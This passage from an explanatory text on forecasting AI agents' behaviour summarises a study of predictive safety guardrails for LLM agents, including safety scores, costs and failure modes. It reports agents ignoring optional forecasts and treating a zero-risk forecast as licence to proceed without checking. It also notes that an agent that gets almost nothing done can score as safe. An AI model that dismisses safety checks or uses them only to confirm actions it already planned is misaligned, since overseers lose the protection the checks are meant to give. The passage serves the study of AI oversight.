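- If programmers write the goal into the system, they know what it is. But the most capable AI systems don't have a goal written into them in this way. Developers train them to reduce an error measure that doesn't reveal much about what they will do.

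This is a good objection to assuming that a system's goal is known. But predicting a result takes much less information than predicting the steps. The beginner can learn from a thousand past games that the chess program wins, without being able to predict any move in the next one. Like all evidence from past cases, this has the weakness that the next case may be different. A chess program can only make legal moves, so each game is fairly similar to the last, but an agent with access to files and email can encounter situations unlike any in its tests, as the robot did when it got the paint.

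Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no method can reliably predict whether a highly intelligent system's decisions will be safe. They assume that such a system can't be certain of its decision before it has deliberated. If a simple method could make the prediction, the system could run that method on itself and get the result before deliberating, which contradicts the assumption.

The chess program shows the flaw in this argument. It can establish before searching that its move will be legal, but it has to search to determine which move it will make. The proof about the cleaner's fixed protective routine works the same way. The argument is more persuasive for systems without such built-in limits.

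### Giving agents forecasts of their actions' effects

Even a correct forecast is useful only if someone uses it properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when given forecasts of their actions' consequences in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A language model made the forecasts, and in the main experiments the same model controlled the agent.

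The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they received no forecasts. In the second, they could ask for a forecast and were free to ignore it. In the third, software blocked any proposed action that the forecast marked as too risky, and the agent had to revise it. The table shows safety scores out of 100 for a set of computer tasks with rules about tools and data.

| Model | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Enforced checks |
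|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Enforced checks improved all four safety scores, but they used about 6.3 times as many tokens as working without forecasts. Task completion scores also fell, from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT-5.6-Terra.

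The results were worse in simulated household tasks. With enforced checks, the share of Gemini's runs that were both successful and confirmed to be safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the other three models' shares fell. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share was 27.5% without the option to request a forecast and 22.0% with it, even though it never used the option in these tasks.

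Agents often didn't use the optional forecasts. In the computer tasks, they asked for a forecast at least once in 25% to 47% of runs, depending on the model. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the researchers recorded a safety improvement in at most 20% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs. Some were fairly accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions, much like the agent that always reports "harmless". Several models caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

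Another experiment tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered. Replacing the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text raised its safety score by 3.5 points compared with the normal enforced checks, but lowered its task completion score by 10.5 points. Completely inverting the forecasts raised its safety score to 90.1 and lowered its task completion score to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break rules, so a higher safety score doesn't show that it used the forecasts well.

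The researchers also tried each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and based the feedback on what happened. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary forecasts. Testing one action at a time can't rule out harm from a later action.

In some runs, agents treated a forecast as reassurance. One agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further. Zhao and colleagues found that some models identified risks on their own when they had no forecasts, but when they received forecasts, they used them to confirm actions they had already prepared.
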